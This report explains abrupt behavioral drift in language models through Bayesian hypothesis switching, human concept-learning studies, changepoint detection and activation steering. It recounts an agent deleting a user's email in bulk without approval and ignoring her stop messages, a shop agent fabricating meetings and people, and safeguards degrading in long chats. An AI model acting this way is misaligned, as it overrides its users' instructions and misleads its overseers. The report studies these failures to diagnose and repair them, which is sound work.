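# Abrupt Hypothesis Switching in Long Contexts and Behavioral Drift in Language Models

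## Basic concepts: context, hypotheses and drift

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next piece, given the text so far. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model's behavior can still change during one long interaction. A chatbot may take on a different character, or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a command line) may break a rule it followed an hour earlier. Behavioral drift is the general name for such departures from the model's initial behavior or from what its instructions call for. Drift can be gradual or abrupt, and researchers disagree about the cause.

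In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, under instructions that described it as "a digital agent". *Project Vend* reports that on the afternoon of March 31, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign the contract. By the next morning it was offering to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic security.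 Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with security that explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to running the shop as before. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic writes that it does not understand what triggered the confusion.

### Tokens, context and in-context learning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are typically short words or fragments of longer ones. Its context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. In a chat, the context consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. An agent's context also includes the result of every tool call. The software appends each token the model produces to the context, so the model reads its own earlier output when producing the next token.

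The model's only record of the conversation is the context. If its behavior changes while its weights do not, the cause must be the context or chance. Chance plays a role because the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. Drift is a change in those probabilities, so a single odd reply may be chance rather than drift.

Contexts lose text as well as gaining it. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The shop's full history would not have fit in Claudius's window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes. Much agent software now handles this problem by compaction, in which a model condenses the older part of the history into a short summary that replaces it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites practitioners who trigger compaction after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, so an agent that works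 for hours may have its history compacted many times.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by its context, with no change to its weights, whereas in-weights learning happens during training. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave models of the GPT-3.5 generation a sequence of coin flips to continue. Given only a few flips, the models produced random-looking sequences. When the sequence repeated heads, tails, tails for long enough, they switched quite sharply to repeating it, and at 39 flips their predictions followed the pattern strongly. Those models are long out of date, but the task is small enough to work through by hand.

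### How evidence adds up

Suppose an observer sees flips in groups of three and considers two hypotheses, or possible explanations of what generates them. One is a fair coin, and the other is a fixed rule that repeats heads, tails, tails. Before seeing any flips, the observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability. In this example, the prior odds of the rule against the coin are 1 to 64. The likelihood of an observation is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to it. A group that reads heads, tails, tails has likelihood 1 under the rule and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 under the fair coin. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the observation. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each prior by the corresponding likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

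Dividing one posterior by the other removes the rescaling, since the same factor applies to both, and taking the natural logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log likelihood ratio

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so zero means the two are equally likely. The log likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the observation than the other did. Here every group that fits the rule adds ln 8, or about 2.08.

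| Groups seen | Log-odds for the rule | Probability of the rule | Chance that the next flip is heads (averaging) | Chance that the next flip is heads (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.16 | 1.5% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | −2.08 | 11.1% | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 75% | tie |
| 3 | +2.08 | 88.9% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | +4.16 | 98.5% | 99% | 100% |

Each group carries equal evidence and so raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability follows an S-curve. The first group adds about 10 percentage points, the second and third add 39 each, and the fourth adds 10 again. The middle groups move the probability more because the hypotheses are then closer to equally likely. The switch point, written N*, is the amount of context at which the log-odds cross zero, which here is two groups, or six flips. If the rule had started at odds of 1 to 512, the switch would have come one group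 later and been just as steep.

The last two columns show how belief translates into behavior under model averaging and model selection. Model averaging weights the predictions of all hypotheses by their probabilities. Model selection uses only the most probable hypothesis, so its prediction jumps from 50% to 100% as the log-odds pass zero. Bigelow and colleagues took the sharp transitions in GPT-3.5 as a sign of model selection. But with only two hypotheses, averaging also produces a fairly steep curve, so steepness alone cannot distinguish the two.

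A single wrong flip eliminates a strict rule for good, because the rule gives that flip a likelihood of zero. Hypotheses about writers or situations have to tolerate exceptions. If the rule allowed each flip to be wrong one time in ten, a correct flip would add ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, and a wrong flip would subtract 1.61, so one wrong flip would cancel nearly three correct ones.

The same arithmetic applies to other rival hypotheses, such as "an AI assistant is writing these messages" and "a human shopkeeper is writing them". In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) base a model of persona changes on the same sum of prior log-odds and evidence. Such a model describes how behavior responds to context, and it can fit well even if no part of the network carries out the calculation in this form.

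### Persona, goal and policy drift

Persona drift is behavioral drift in the character, voice or values a model presents. The shopkeeper is an example, but without a control. To isolate the effect in *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of real coding sessions at various points and asked a model an unrelated question in each copy. They also asked the question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Asked about its favorite programming language, one model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. Ding and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean only a change in observable responses, and do not assume that the model has a lasting identity that could change.

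Goal drift is behavioral drift in the objective an agent's actions serve. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stock-trading simulation in which an agent's system prompt sets the goal of maximizing a fund's profits, while stakeholders send messages pressing for lower emissions. The more of its money the agent holds in low-emission stocks, the further it has drifted. Goal drift can be hard to notice while it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that are each plausible in context, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

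Policy drift is behavioral drift in the working rules an agent follows while its stated goal stays the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The agent kept the goal of clearing the inbox but dropped the requirement to wait for her approval. It deleted mail in bulk and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue blamed compaction, saying the inbox was so large that the software condensed the history and lost her instruction. Chen produced the same failure under controlled conditions. Seven models never broke a rule while it was fully visible, but broke it in 30% of trials after one compaction.

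Published terms do not match these three exactly. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal drift" for coding agents that keep building the requested features but break a written rule about how to build them, which this report calls policy drift. The nearest published term to policy drift is "constraint drift", which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) defines as a loss of operational force, meaning that the rule may still be in the prompt but no longer governs the action that matters. "Policy drift" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses it for a change during training, and therefore in the weights.

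That difference matters in practice because retraining or replacing a model also changes its behavior. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. By the company's figures, undesirable responses in mental health emergencies fell by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, and users could see the new behavior in the first message of a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) also describes drift within a conversation. A user who brings up suicide early in a chat may get the number of a crisis line, as intended, yet much later in the same chat ChatGPT may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI explains that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the training's effect on the output must weaken. Opening a new session with the same instructions is a rough way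 to distinguish drift from an update. Drift should disappear in the new session unless saved notes carry it over, while the effects of an update will remain.

A constant error rate is a different problem from drift. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, even though it is no more likely to make an error at the last step than at the first.

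### Inference, copying or fading instructions

The main disagreement is over whether behavior changes because the model infers something new from its context, because it copies and amplifies that context, or because its instructions lose influence.

All three explanations fit the shop episode. If the model infers who is writing, the talk of a contract signing was evidence for a human, and at some point that hypothesis became more probable than the one in the system prompt. Copying would explain the episode without any hypotheses. The agent would have written one human-sounding claim, read it back as part of its context and produced more of the same. Menon and colleagues note that earlier work on goal drift named this sort of pattern-matching as the main cause. In their own tests, several recent models that had withstood pressure began to drift when they continued a transcript from a weaker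 agent that had already drifted. The third possibility is that the line about being a digital agent lost influence as the context grew. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a version of this idea in which the growing conversation progressively outweighs the system prompt in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next.

These accounts are compatible, and much of the evidence fits more than one. For example, a transcript full of drifted trades provides both a pattern to copy and evidence about which goal is in force. Experiments that change the context separate the accounts better. Chen tested one model, GLM-5.1, with a rule left visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens and found no violations. When the history was replaced with a summary that omitted the rule, the model violated it in 60% of trials. Restoring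 the rule to the summary eliminated the violations. In this case, violations depended on whether the rule was present rather than on the length of the context, although 5,900 tokens is short for an agent that runs all day.

The cause of drift determines what someone who leaves an agent running for hours should watch for and how to repair it. If the model is inferring from its context, the content of that context matters and its length alone is harmless. A long period without visible drift is then only weakly reassuring, because behavior hardly changes until the log-odds approach zero, and a correction has to supply enough counter-evidence to outweigh what has accumulated. If the model is copying its earlier behavior, the first slip matters most. The operator should delete it from the context, since arguing with it would leave it there, and should avoid giving a drifted transcript to a fresh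 model. If instructions fade or vanish, the operator should restore them. Chen did this by carrying the rule through every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to 0%.

A repair can work without identifying the cause of the drift. Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant persona in nearly every model they measured by inserting one short reminder exchange, but their placebo controls suggest that the exchange may work as a generic reset, regardless of what it reminds the model of. No single remedy works for every kind of drift, either. Compaction did not reliably clear the persona drift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, and it caused the policy drift in Chen's tests. Testing beforehand helps only if it includes the relevant conditions. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small trial inbox, but the size of the real inbox triggered compaction.

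## How people switch hypotheses and detect change

In the 1960s, psychologists disagreed over whether people learn a rule gradually or jump from guessing to knowing. Their experiments with decks of cards are relevant to language models because they showed that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individuals, and that an abrupt change can occur without a gradual build-up of evidence.

### Learning a rule in one jump

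In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Trabasso and Bower (1964) asked 120 junior college students to sort cards into four categories determined by color and shape. Each card showed an orange or blue circle or triangle. The figure's size, its position and the position of a line also varied but were irrelevant. After each student named a category, the experimenter showed the right one. One group of 40 had to work out both relevant dimensions. Two other groups of 40 received half of the answer in advance, so they had only one dimension left to find and could be right half the time by guessing.

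If people learn gradually, each correct answer should strengthen the link between a feature, such as orange, and its category, so accuracy should climb before the last mistake. An all-or-none theory holds that students try one rule at a time, stay at chance while the rule is wrong, and make no more errors after finding the right one. In the two groups that had to find one dimension, accuracy before each student's last error was flat at about 55%. Students made an average of 4.31 errors in the first half of that stretch and 4.23 in the second. They did about as well after a mistake (54.4% correct) as after a right answer (55.4%). Trabasso and Bower had no explanation for why the rate was 55% rather than 50%.

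The full task gave a sharper test because a student could know neither rule, one rule or both, with predicted accuracies of one quarter, one half and 100%. Before the last error, accuracy rose from about a quarter to about a half, as predicted. With a learning rate estimated from the easier groups, the two-rule model predicted 18.56 errors per student, and the students made an average of 18.65. A rival model, in which people memorize the four kinds of card separately, predicted 15.90.

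### Why averages look gradual

The same students' scores form a smooth curve when pooled. Across the two groups with one dimension to find, accuracy was 56% over the first five cards, 80% over the fifth set of five and 96% over the tenth. On the all-or-none account, the average rose because more and more students had made their jump, not because any individual improved gradually.

The arithmetic is short. If every student has the same chance θ of solving the problem on each card, the average accuracy on card n is

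1 − 0.5 × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹

Trabasso and Bower estimated θ at about 0.047, so half of the students should have solved the problem by about the fifteenth card. Although the formula assumes that students learn only in jumps, it produces a smooth curve like the one a class of gradual learners would produce. An average over people, or over repeated runs of a model, therefore cannot show whether learning is abrupt.

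Individual records consist of right and wrong answers, so a student whose accuracy climbs from 50% to 100% over four or five cards leaves almost the same record as one whose accuracy jumps. Flat performance before the last error rules out a long, slow climb, but not a short one.

### One hypothesis at a time

The flat stretch is hard to explain with model averaging, because a growing suspicion that color matters would then affect people's answers before they were convinced. Model selection explains it better.

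A person might also sample, adopting one hypothesis at random with a chance equal to its posterior probability. In the earlier example of the coin that might repeat heads, tails, tails, the repeating rule had a probability of 89% after three groups. Out of 100 people who sample, about 89 would be certain that the next flip is heads and 11 would give heads a 50% chance. Their average prediction is 94%, the same as that of one person who averages, so a group's average can look Bayesian even when each person holds a single hypothesis.

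The hypotheses held across a group can keep matching the posterior without everyone choosing again after each observation. Suppose each person keeps their current hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood it gave the latest observation, and otherwise draws a new one from the updated posterior. If the group's hypotheses were distributed according to the prior before the observation, they will match the posterior after it. This is a version of "win-stay, lose-sample", in which people keep a hypothesis that works and draw again when it fails.

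The card-sorting theory used a similar but cruder rule. *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966) describes a learner who keeps a hypothesis after a correct answer and, after an error, draws another from the whole pool, including those that have already failed. Because the learner doesn't remember which hypotheses failed, the chance of finding the right one is the same at every error. The learner accumulates no evidence, and its behavior gives no warning before it jumps to the right hypothesis.

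Two experiments tested how much people carry over. In the earlier one, which Trabasso and Bower summarize, the experimenter swapped the two answers partway through the problem, before the student had solved it. If practice had been strengthening a link between a cue and a category, that link would have been wrong after the swap and should have caused more errors. But students whose answers were swapped made about as many errors before solving the problem as students whose answers stayed the same.

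The 1966 experiment switched the rule back and forth between two dimensions, such as the position of a dot and the shape of a figure. Each time a student made a second error, the experimenter called the answer correct and, without saying so, changed to a rule on the other dimension that made it correct. Someone without memory should find this no harder than a problem in which both cues always give the answer, since settling on either one leads to success. But students made an average of 6.75 errors that they were told about, compared with 4.14 when both cues worked throughout. Trabasso and Bower concluded that people set aside a cue that has just proved inconsistent and return to it only after they have forgotten why they dropped it.

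People in these experiments needed far more evidence than an ideal reasoner would. Each labeled card rules out about half of the remaining simple rules, so in the 1964 task where students had to find one dimension, a student with perfect memory would have needed only a handful of cards. Students actually averaged 10.6 errors at 55% accuracy, which corresponds to about two dozen cards, so the evidence had favored the right rule well before most of them found it.

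### Evidence against pure jumps

The all-or-none model did not fully fit the 1964 data. Error counts varied less between students than the model predicted, with a standard deviation of 7.92 rather than 10.59. We would expect this if the chance of solving the problem rose as people went along, but a memoryless search keeps that chance constant.

Results with children are also mixed on whether learning is all-or-none. *Mathematical concept formation in children* uses the same two-state model, in which an individual's learning curve stays flat until the last error. *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task* found an all-or-none model inadequate. The children in that experiment still gave few correct solutions until late, so learning can be concentrated near the end without happening in a single step.

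Tests of these models usually looked only at right and wrong answers, which left open what people do between errors. Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, looked at the hypotheses themselves in a complex task and found that neither the number of errors nor the content of the feedback was a major factor in success. They suggest that people draw from organized subsets of hypotheses. If so, a person may change hypotheses several times while performance stays flat, and the single visible jump in performance marks only the last change.

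Card sorting is a favorable setting for finding jumps because it has a short list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. Results from it provide little evidence about how people learn skills with many parts, which a person could acquire one small jump at a time.

### Searching for a better theory

A student sorting cards knows all the dimensions in advance, but a child working out how magnets behave has to invent the categories as well as the rules. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) simulated the child's kind of learning in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*. Their program holds one theory, written as a few logical laws, and proposes random edits to it. It tends to accept edits that raise the theory's posterior probability and sometimes accepts edits that lower it, though less often over time.

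In one set of 60 simulations, the program had to discover laws such as "if an eagle is a bird and a bird is an animal, then an eagle is an animal". It found the whole theory in 52 runs and part of it in the other eight. A typical run stopped improving through many rejected edits, then improved suddenly when the right one came up, while the average over all runs rose smoothly. Because the learners were simulated, the results show only that a random search can produce the irregular progress that psychologists describe in children.

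Every run had all of its data from the start, so new evidence cannot have caused the leaps. The learner took time to find the better theory. In other simulations, Ullman and colleagues varied the evidence by adding metal objects that magnets attract but that are not magnets themselves. With one or two of these, most runs settled on a theory with a single class of interacting objects and treated the pairs that failed to attract each other as noise. With more of them, there were too many exceptions to treat as noise, and more runs adopted a theory with two classes. Both time and evidence therefore influence when a learner switches, and the log-odds between two theories may cross zero long before the learner finds the better one.

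Real children seem to make a leap when they learn to count. They first learn to recite the number words, then spend roughly a year learning what "one", "two" and "three" mean. A child who has learned only "one" and "two" can hand over two objects on request, but gives a handful when asked for three or more. At about three and a half, children suddenly work out the meanings of all the remaining words they can recite. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) models this as a competition between short programs that map a set of objects to a number word. One program lists separate cases for one, two and three objects. Another counts by removing objects until one remains and moving one word along the recited list for each object removed.

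The counting program works for every number, but the model gives it a low prior probability because it is recursive (it calls itself). With the model's typical settings and a list of ten words, hearing "five" for a set of five objects has a probability of 0.775 under the counting program and 0.1 under a program with no meaning for "five". Each such word adds ln 7.75, or about 2.05, to the log-odds in favor of counting. The penalty for recursion is 25 on the same scale, so it takes about a dozen correctly used words for larger numbers to offset it, and these words are rare in speech to children. As simulated evidence accumulates, the most probable program changes from one that defines a single number word to ones that define two and then three, and then jumps to the counting program.

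The size of the penalty is a free parameter, and values from about 20 to 65 reproduce the stages seen in children. With no extra penalty the jump comes too early, soon after the model learns "one", and with a penalty of 100 the model lingers at the "four" stage. Piantadosi and colleagues can therefore explain why the stages come in this order and why the last one is sudden, but not the age at which it happens. Their curves show the probability of each stage, which they interpret as the share of children who have reached it, so these curves too describe a population.

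### Detecting that the world has changed

All of these learners assume that the right answer stays the same. In the card-sorting model, a student who finds the rule keeps it for good, provided the problem does not change. A learner who allows for change has to decide how much of the past evidence is still relevant.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact method for detecting changes in data that arrive one observation at a time. They assume the data fall into stretches, each with its own fixed parameters, such as the average of a measurement. A change point separates one stretch from the next, and the parameters after it are independent of those before it. Because change points cannot be observed directly, the method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point. The hazard rate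 is the assumed probability of a change point at each step. If it is constant at 0.02, changes come once every 50 observations on average.

With each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

1. **Predict.** For each possible run length, compute how probable the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. **Grow.** Multiply the probability of each run length by that prediction and by one minus the hazard rate. This is the case in which the run continues, so its length goes up by one.
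3. **Reset.** Multiply the probability of each run length by the same prediction and by the hazard rate, and add up the results. The total is the weight on a run length of zero.
4. **Rescale.** Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. **Update.** Add the observation to the data of every continuing run. The run of length zero starts again from the prior.

The algorithm forecasts the next observation by averaging the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probability. The forecast can still change quickly, because a few surprising observations can shift most of the weight from a long run to a short one. A single surprising observation shifts much less, and the long run regains its weight if the next observations look normal.

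Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken during the drilling of a well, where the average shifts from one layer of rock to the next. The estimated run length fell to zero near the visible jumps, and the forecast became less certain just afterward because it was based on little data. They chose the expected gap between changes by hand, using 250 measurements for the well and 1,000 weeks for a record of coal mining disasters. This gap sets the hazard rate, which is an assumption about the world, and a learner that assumes the wrong rate will react too slowly or too readily.

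### A coin that starts landing heads

Suppose a coin gives 50 heads and 50 tails, then lands heads every time. One learner believes that the coin has always been either fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time, and starts with even odds. As with the error-tolerant rule described earlier, each head adds about 0.59 to the log-odds for the biased coin and each tail subtracts 1.61. After the first 100 flips the log-odds are −51.1, and it takes 87 heads in a row to bring them above zero. By then the coin has landed heads in 137 of 187 flips, or 73%, which fits neither hypothesis well.

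A second learner thinks that a fair coin may turn into the biased one, with a hazard rate of 0.02 before each flip. It is sure at the start of the run that this has not happened yet. At each flip it adds the chance of a new change and then weighs the result:

new odds of a change = (old odds + 0.02) / 0.98 × 0.9/0.5

| Heads in a row | Fixed coins: log-odds for the biased coin | Changing coin: probability that it has changed |
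|---|---|---|
| 0 | −51.1 | 0% |
| 1 | −50.5 | 4% |
| 2 | −49.9 | 9% |
| 3 | −49.3 | 19% |
| 4 | −48.7 | 31% |
| 5 | −48.1 | 47% |
| 6 | −47.6 | 62% |
| 87 | +0.1 | over 99% |

This learner switches hypotheses after six heads, or after seven if the change can come only after a flip, as in the steps that Adams and MacKay list. The two learners give each head the same weight but differ in how much the first 100 flips count against the new hypothesis. The learner with fixed coins treats those flips as evidence about the current coin, while the learner that allows for change treats them as evidence about the coin as it used to be. Because a change could come before any flip, the second learner's log-odds for the new hypothesis, just before it sees the next flip, never fall below ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9, however long the balanced record is.

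The hazard rate sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. The learner needs ten heads in a row to infer a change at a rate of 0.002, six at 0.02, and only two at 0.2. A fair coin produces two heads in a quarter of all pairs of flips. Even at 0.02 false alarms are common, since a fair coin gives six heads in a row somewhere in 100 flips slightly more than half the time. The learner is also slower if it does not know the coin's bias before or after a change. If it considers every bias equally likely, it needs eight heads at 0.02 instead of six.

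The students whose sorting rule switched between the dot and the shape were more like the learner with fixed coins. Nobody had told them that the rule could change, and they kept avoiding cues they had rejected under the old rule. On Trabasso and Bower's account, they eventually stopped because they forgot those rejections. Forgetting had roughly the same effect as a hazard rate, because it reduced the influence of old evidence, but it did not require the students to infer that anything had changed.

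### Two sources of sudden change

Behavior can therefore flip because evidence starts to favor another of the hypotheses that the learner takes to be fixed, or because the learner infers that the world has changed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, distinguish three other explanations for a surprise: random noise, isolated exceptions and a kind of rule that the learner has not yet considered.

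The two sources can produce equally steep switches, but they depend on history in different ways. With fixed hypotheses, only the total evidence matters, so shuffling the flips leaves the final log-odds the same. Doubling the balanced record to 100 heads and 100 tails doubles the deficit, and the learner then needs 174 heads in a row. For a learner who expects change, order matters. Six heads can persuade it if they come at the end of the record, but not if they are scattered among tails. If this learner is still sure that the coin has not yet changed, doubling the balanced record makes no difference, and it again needs only six heads.

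## First view: accumulated evidence tips the model to another hypothesis

The first explanation of sudden drift treats a language model as a learner with a fixed set of hypotheses, whose behavior switches when accumulated evidence moves the log-odds past zero. On this view, the message just before a switch may be quite ordinary, because earlier messages had already moved the log-odds most of the way.

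The idea came from the psychology of learning. In their 2023 coin-flip paper, Bigelow and colleagues point to the simulations of children's counting and theory-building as precedents.

### Coin flips that turn into a pattern

In the main coin-flip task, Bigelow and colleagues told the model that the flips might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm, then gave it the start of a sequence, such as heads, tails, tails repeated. To measure whether the model had detected the pattern, they computed the probability it assigned to every possible run of six further flips. Three of the 64 runs fit the pattern, one for each point in the cycle where a run can start. A model that treats the flips as random assigns those three a total probability of about 5%. In one version of GPT-3.5, the total stayed low for short sequences, then rose steeply to nearly 100% as the sequences got longer.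 In another version, the curves for longer patterns were smoother and never got that high.

In a second task, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 judged whether a sequence of flips came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. Across nine repeating patterns, the model was at first highly confident that the flips were random, then within a short stretch became highly confident that they were not, at a length that varied by pattern. With 20 truly random sequences, the average probability of the answer "random" leveled off at about 0.6 instead of falling to nearly zero, so length alone did not cause the switch.

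Bigelow and colleagues argued for model selection because these curves had a plateau, a steep change and a second plateau, whereas they expected model averaging to produce a gradual change. But strict selection would produce a vertical step, and the observed curves were steep but smooth. So they also describe a "soft" selection, which raises each hypothesis's probability to a power τ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. This is the same as model averaging when τ is 1 and approaches strict selection as τ grows.

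With two hypotheses, raising the probabilities to the power τ multiplies the log-odds by τ. The switch point stays the same, and the curve around it gets steeper. Stronger evidence and a correspondingly stronger prior would have the same effect under plain averaging.

A model that repeats a pattern may also have lost track of the prompt and be continuing only the last few words. To test this, Bigelow and colleagues took ten multiple-choice exam questions, put a long run of alternating heads and tails where the answer should have been, and looked at what text-davinci-003 predicted next. For most questions, it kept a high probability of returning to the answer, even after hundreds of tokens of coin flips. This is evidence against the simplest kind of copying, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds, because coin flips are out of place after an exam question, whereas continuing the pattern was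 a reasonable answer in the original task.

Most of the earlier GPT models showed no sign of learning the patterns in the judgment task. The smallest, text-ada-001, produced an S-shaped curve, but it changed at about 50 flips regardless of the pattern. This looks more like a response to length than to evidence. Even text-davinci-003 had less clean transitions on patterns of eight to twelve flips.

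### A formula for the log-odds

The coin-flip paper showed that behavior could switch, but gave no way to calculate where the switch would happen. The 2025 belief dynamics model, which Bigelow and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides a way to do this. It covers both in-context learning and activation steering, which means adding a vector to a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to make a behavior more or less likely.

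The model compares a target hypothesis, such as a particular persona, with a rival that stands for everything else:

log-odds of the target = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples in the context, all of which fit the target.
- b is the prior log-odds, before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona that the model does not usually present.
- γ (gamma) sets how much evidence the examples carry.
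- α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose force.
- m is the strength of the steering, positive toward the target and negative away from it.
- a is the change in log-odds that one unit of steering produces.

The probability of the target is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), the S-curve from the coin example. One line of the paper puts minus signs in front of both the prior and the evidence, which is correct only if the exponent in the S-curve has the opposite sign, as it does in the paper's appendix.

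Bigelow and colleagues equate the probability of the target hypothesis with the probability that the language model gives the target's answer. Model averaging predicts this if the target always gives that answer and its rival never does. The 2025 model therefore does not need the strict model selection that the 2023 paper argued for. It does not rule out soft selection either, because a, b and γ are fitted to data, and a factor of τ would only make all three larger. The claim that evidence tips the language model from one hypothesis to another could be true whichever of these is right.

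### Why later examples count for less

In the worked coin example, every group that fit the rule added the same amount to the log-odds. The belief dynamics model starts with a similar assumption, that a hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount for each answer in the context that doesn't fit it. All N answers fit the target and none fit the rival, so the evidence for the target should grow in proportion to N.

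Language models learn from their context more slowly than that. Several studies had found that a model's error on the nth example follows a power law: it falls toward a floor, and the remaining gap is about A/n^α, where A is a constant. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence from each example shrinks at the same rate. The total after N examples is then

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1−α) × N^(1−α)

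and γ is the constant A/(1−α). If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

The discount comes from research on training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on mixtures of simple tasks, such as guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn. Their two hypotheses were strategies the network could adopt, either memorizing the tasks in the training data or learning a general method that also works on new ones. N was the number of training steps. The general method is simpler and so has the higher prior, but memorizing fits the training data better, and with enough training some networks switched from the general method to memorizing. The formula's probabilities correlated at 0.98 or above with the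 networks' observed position between the two strategies. The researchers modeled the networks' predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies, but the change was still fastest around the point where the strategies were equally probable.

Bayes' rule does not require the discount. Researchers observed it and then built it into the Bayesian model, and the belief dynamics paper does not explain why it holds. One possible reason is redundancy, since the fortieth statement from a questionnaire overlaps with the first thirty-nine and reveals less about the person answering. In that case, α would depend on how varied the context is. A conversation that kept adding new kinds of evidence could then tip a language model to another hypothesis sooner than we would expect from an α estimated on a repetitive questionnaire.

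### Why steering acts like a change of prior

To build a steering vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues recorded the model's activations on questions paired with the persona's answer and on questions paired with the opposite answer. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding m times this difference to the activations at one layer steers the model as it processes any text.

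The argument that this changes the prior depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose that v is the list of activations, d is the concept's direction, and the log-odds of the concept are a weighted sum w·v plus a constant, where the weights w point along d. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, so the weighted sum becomes

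w·(v + m·d) = w·v + m × (w·d)

The extra term in the formula, a·m, does not contain v, so it is the same whatever text the model is reading. In Bayes' rule, the prior is the part of the log-odds that does not depend on the evidence, so adding a constant to the log-odds is arithmetically the same as changing the prior.

This gives a testable prediction. If steering made each example more persuasive, it would increase γ and make the learning curve steeper. If steering changed the prior instead, it should shift the curve sideways without changing its shape when the horizontal axis is N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues found that steering toward a persona shifted the curve toward fewer examples and steering away shifted it toward more, with a similar shape in both cases.

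The relationship held only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant values of m from −3 to 3 on three questionnaires and from −1.5 to 1.5 on the other two. Under stronger steering, the answers moved toward an even split between yes and no, even when the context was long. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of building the vectors may be flawed.

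In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a case where the linear assumption fails. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. In its activations, the different averages lay along a curved path. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 toward one of 700 brought the average prediction to 500 at the midpoint, but it made the predictions far too spread out, even though both endpoints had the same spread. Steering along the curved path kept the spread much closer to the correct value. Straight-line steering had changed the model's belief about the spread as well as the average, so it is less precise than changing a single prior.

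### Where the switch falls

The switch point follows from setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The formula applies when a·m + b is negative. If that sum is positive, the target is ahead before the first example, so no switch occurs.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −6 + 0.75√N, which reaches zero when √N = 8, so N* is 64. The table shows how the probability of the target changes with the number of examples, both for these prior log-odds and for values one unit higher and lower.

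| Examples | Log-odds (b = −6) | Probability (b = −6) | Probability (b = −5) | Probability (b = −7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
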